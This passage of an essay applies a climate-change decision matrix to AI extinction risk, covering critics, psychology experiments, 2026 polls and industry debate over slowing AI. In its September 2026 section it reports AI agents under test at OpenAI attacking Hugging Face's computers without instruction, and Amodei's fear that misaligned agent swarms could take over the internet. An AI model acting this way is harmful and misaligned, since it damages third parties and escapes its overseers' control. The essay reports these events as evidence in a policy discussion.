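Some of the harshest critics agreed with Craven about the climate. In July 2007, a few months after the video appeared, a reader of Zivkovic called the argument "Pascal's climate change wager". Another reader fully accepted the danger of global warming but called the argument "very weak". This reader thought the evidence was strong enough to ignore the boxes in which warming is not real and simply compare the cost of acting with the much higher cost of not acting. In this reader's view, the evidence was the best part of Craven's case, and he had set it aside.

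William Connolley, a former climate modeller who wrote the blog Stoat, called the video "terrible". He argued that nobody believes in God because of Pascal's wager, so nobody will support climate action because of the grid. A firm atheist gives God's existence a probability of zero, and an "experienced denialist" does the same with a climate catastrophe, so the worst outcome in the grid carries no weight for either of them. Connolley added that a bad argument for cutting emissions is not a reason to avoid cutting them.

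He is right that the grid cannot persuade someone who puts the probability at zero. But he offered no data, and many people who doubt the science are merely unsure, which is the group the grid was made for. The comparison with Pascal also makes the task look harder than it is, since Craven asked only for action, not belief.

When dana1981 recommended the video in 2014, readers saw other obstacles. One thought it would fail with people who understand that they would pay for the policy while others, mostly in the future, would benefit. Such people can accept every box in the grid and still not care about the bottom row. Another thought Craven would be taken more seriously without the silly hats he wore in his later videos, and someone replied that a little self-mockery makes people more willing to hear bad news.

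In a longer exchange about nuclear war, one reader suggested that by Craven's reasoning we should be doing everything we can to prevent such a war, and that since we are not, perhaps we do not really accept his reasoning. The same reader then answered that he could think of nothing he could do to make nuclear war less likely, so for him acting and not acting led to the same outcomes. This is the effectiveness problem again, and it probably explains a good deal of public indifference to large dangers. People may agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still see nothing they could do about it.

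### Experiments on the message

Psychologists have tested parts of Craven's message in controlled experiments. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues gave a representative sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about rising seas. People who read both the best and the worst case trusted the scientists more, and accepted the message more readily, than people in a control group. Adding only the worst case had no such effect. The benefit of giving both disappeared when the scientists admitted that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

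The experiment's results partly favor a decision matrix, because a complete table shows good outcomes as well as bad ones, like the version that raised trust. But Craven's commentary dwelt on the worst outcome and insisted that certainty was unattainable, neither of which helped. The experiment measured trust in a prediction, however, and someone may trust a prediction without wanting to pay for a policy.

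*The future that may (or may not) come* (Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments on people's willingness to act on climate change. The researchers varied how uncertain the effects of climate change sounded, and whether the message stressed possible losses or the chance of avoiding them. Greater uncertainty weakened people's intentions to act when the message stressed losses, but strengthened them when it stressed the chance of avoiding losses. The second experiment suggested that this happened because the messages changed how far people felt their own actions could make a difference. If this carries over to AI, saying "we do not know" together with "everyone may die" would discourage people from acting, and speakers would do better to explain what the precaution could achieve.

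For AI, researchers have paid more attention to whether talk of extinction has the side effect of distracting people from the harm AI does now, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Critics say it does, and the *Nature* editorial that provoked Huw Price made this complaint. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies turn attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

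Swoboda and colleagues found the causal claims poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than worry does, and that it probably caused the increase in worry as well. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less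 worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry to share out, but weaker evidence about institutions. A legislature has a limited number of days and a newspaper has one front page, so discussion of extinction could displace other subjects there even if it does not do so in readers' minds.

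None of these experiments used a decision matrix, so they give only indirect evidence of how well one persuades people. A direct test would give two groups the same facts about a danger, show the matrix to only one group, and ask both some weeks later what they would support. A useful third group would see the matrix with an absurd danger in it. If the absurd version worked just as well, the matrix would be persuading people through the same flaw that Craven's first viewers found in it.

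### Polls on slowing AI

Polls measure opinions shaped by everything people have heard about AI, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one argument. In a poll published on 8 October 2026 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Other polls that autumn had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not to stop it.

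A person can think AI is moving too fast without having extinction in mind. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and that the same share wanted it to protect workers. The two concerns appear to coexist, as we would expect from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

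Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked more directly about human survival. It found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to it, and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 1% could honestly say they are concerned about a potential threat. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans.

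The 86% figure bears most closely on the decision matrix, because independent standards are one of the less burdensome ways to act and people with very different estimates of the danger can agree to them. Support for slowing down is harder to interpret, because a person who answers "too fast" has not said what they would give up to go slower. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Many Americans may therefore consider a false alarm less harmful than their government does, although they might answer differently if it meant delaying a cancer treatment.

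### September 2026

The risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news in September 2026. Many people in the industry were already uneasy. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Then AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Anthropic had less serious incidents of its own.

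The researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement a day earlier. Coxon had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to be.

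Nolan points out that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, senior people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

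The following Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not for a halt. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

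Amodei's case rests on evidence, which Craven had tried to do without. Amodei also wrote about the harm delay can do, recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He comes closest to comparing the rows of a decision matrix when he discusses a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. His argument therefore covers what would be lost if the alarm were false as well as the danger itself.

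Two months later, in the sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so we should ask how to build it as well as whether to. This is a fair criticism of any table with only two rows, "build" and "do not build".

Amodei's rivals supported his essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety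 work to do. Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether the four men meant the same thing by "slow".

President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Amodei shared part of this worry. He had written that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, so he and the White House disagreed more about whether there was any lead to spare than about the danger of losing the race. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that critics in Beijing denounced Amodei's essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook".

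Others attacked Amodei personally. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative newspaper Washington Free Beacon, called him the most annoying chief executive in the country and told him to "shut up and dribble", a taunt a television host once aimed at the basketball player LeBron James.

In *P(doom)*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) agreed with nearly everything Amodei had observed but strongly opposed his essay. Ronacher does not expect extinction. He mainly fears what AI will do to ordinary people if a few American companies control it, and he would rather make companies publish their models for everyone to use. Ronacher thought Amodei's plan would leave the technology with the companies that had caused the trouble. People who look at the same incidents can evidently fill in a decision matrix differently, depending on whether they worry about losing control to AI or to AI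 companies.

Hubinger's estimate spread much further than the reasoning behind it, and people joked about it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked in the rest of its headline whether the columnist should bother to invest in a pension. Its subheading put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90% and advised readers to make the most of it. Hubinger's estimate, however, covered a decade. If a total risk of 10% were spread evenly over those ten years, only about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

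The joke works because a 10% risk matters much more for some decisions than for others. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect a pension lowers its expected value by about a tenth, which is hardly a reason to stop saving. For a government, the same 10% means 800 million expected deaths. Most readers have pensions to think about and no AI policy to decide, so a number meant to alarm them could understandably strike them as a reason to carry on as usual.

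### Trust in the messenger

Much of the argument in September was about why AI companies would warn people about their own product. Sceptics had two main theories. One was that the warnings were marketing, since a technology that might end the world must be very powerful and therefore worth investing in. The other was that the companies were seeking *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to the benefit of its largest companies. That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture before.

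In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that anyone can read Amodei's essay neutrally. Readers who think of Amodei as the good man of AI will see responsible leadership, while those who think he is a huckster will see another sales pitch. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay its sale of shares. Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, likewise sees real worry thoroughly mixed up with self-interest. He doubts that people can report their own motives accurately, because we all tell ourselves flattering stories about them. If so, knowing whether Amodei is sincere will not settle whether his advice is good.

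People already distrusted these companies before the warnings. In August the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that most said they did not trust any of the nine executives listed. Of the respondents, 69% distrusted Altman and 70% distrusted Musk, and only 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the most popular of the nine. In the same month, Euronews reported in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself.

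Suppose two people each give the danger a probability of 5%, then read an essay warning of it by the head of an AI company. The first thinks there was a 60% chance that such a warning would be published if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not. This person should raise the estimate to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 14%. The second thinks the warning is all marketing and had a 60% chance of appearing either way, so this person's estimate should stay at 5%. A precaution with a break-even probability of 10% is now worth taking for the first person but not for the second.

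But the second person has no reason to go *below* 5%. That would make sense only if companies were more likely to warn about a false danger than about a real one. People who decide that AI must be safe because its makers are exaggerating have made this mistake, which is easy to make when the person giving the warning is unpopular.

Some of the September warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing than others. Coxon gave up his job and criticised both of the companies he had worked for. That makes his sincerity more credible, but large companies employ thousands of people, and a few might resign in alarm even if there were nothing to fear. For someone who trusts nobody in the industry, the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because outsiders can investigate it, and an estimate of 10% is the weakest because they can't check it.

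Companies can also gain some credibility by doing things that are bad for business. David Sacks, a former Trump official, more or less dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The test was reasonable but rather crude, since a company might be sincere and still think that slowing down alone would only help its rivals. Anthropic partly met the challenge with a six-week delay in November. It also offered to admit outside evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

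Karpf is skeptical of placing evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the law requires it, with the threat of heavy fines behind them. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at an AI company. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. This seems to me a poor reason to give up on the idea, since a government could require the access and pay for the evaluators.

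That would turn the companies' promise into a check on them, which is closer to the independent standards that 86% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll said they wanted.

Craven tried to design his 2007 grid so that viewers would not have to trust anyone, but once he brought in a probability, he also had to help his readers decide whom to believe. Connolley, who disliked the grid, agreed that most people rely on trust for what they know about the climate. The same is true of AI, with the added difficulty that many of the people who know most about the danger work for the companies creating it.

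The climate debate also shows that scepticism can grow when trust follows party lines. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after an early Microsoft chatbot alarmed its users, notes that a large part of the American public became more sceptical about climate change while the scientific evidence was getting stronger. The post attributes this to the social rewards of agreeing with the people around us. It tentatively recommends that anyone warning about AI show respect, admit uncertainty and give listeners time to think, but it does not test this advice.

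Views on AI show some signs of a similar split. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. But Ortutay and Sanders describe the worry about the speed of development as bipartisan, and few people in their poll thought either party was better at handling AI.
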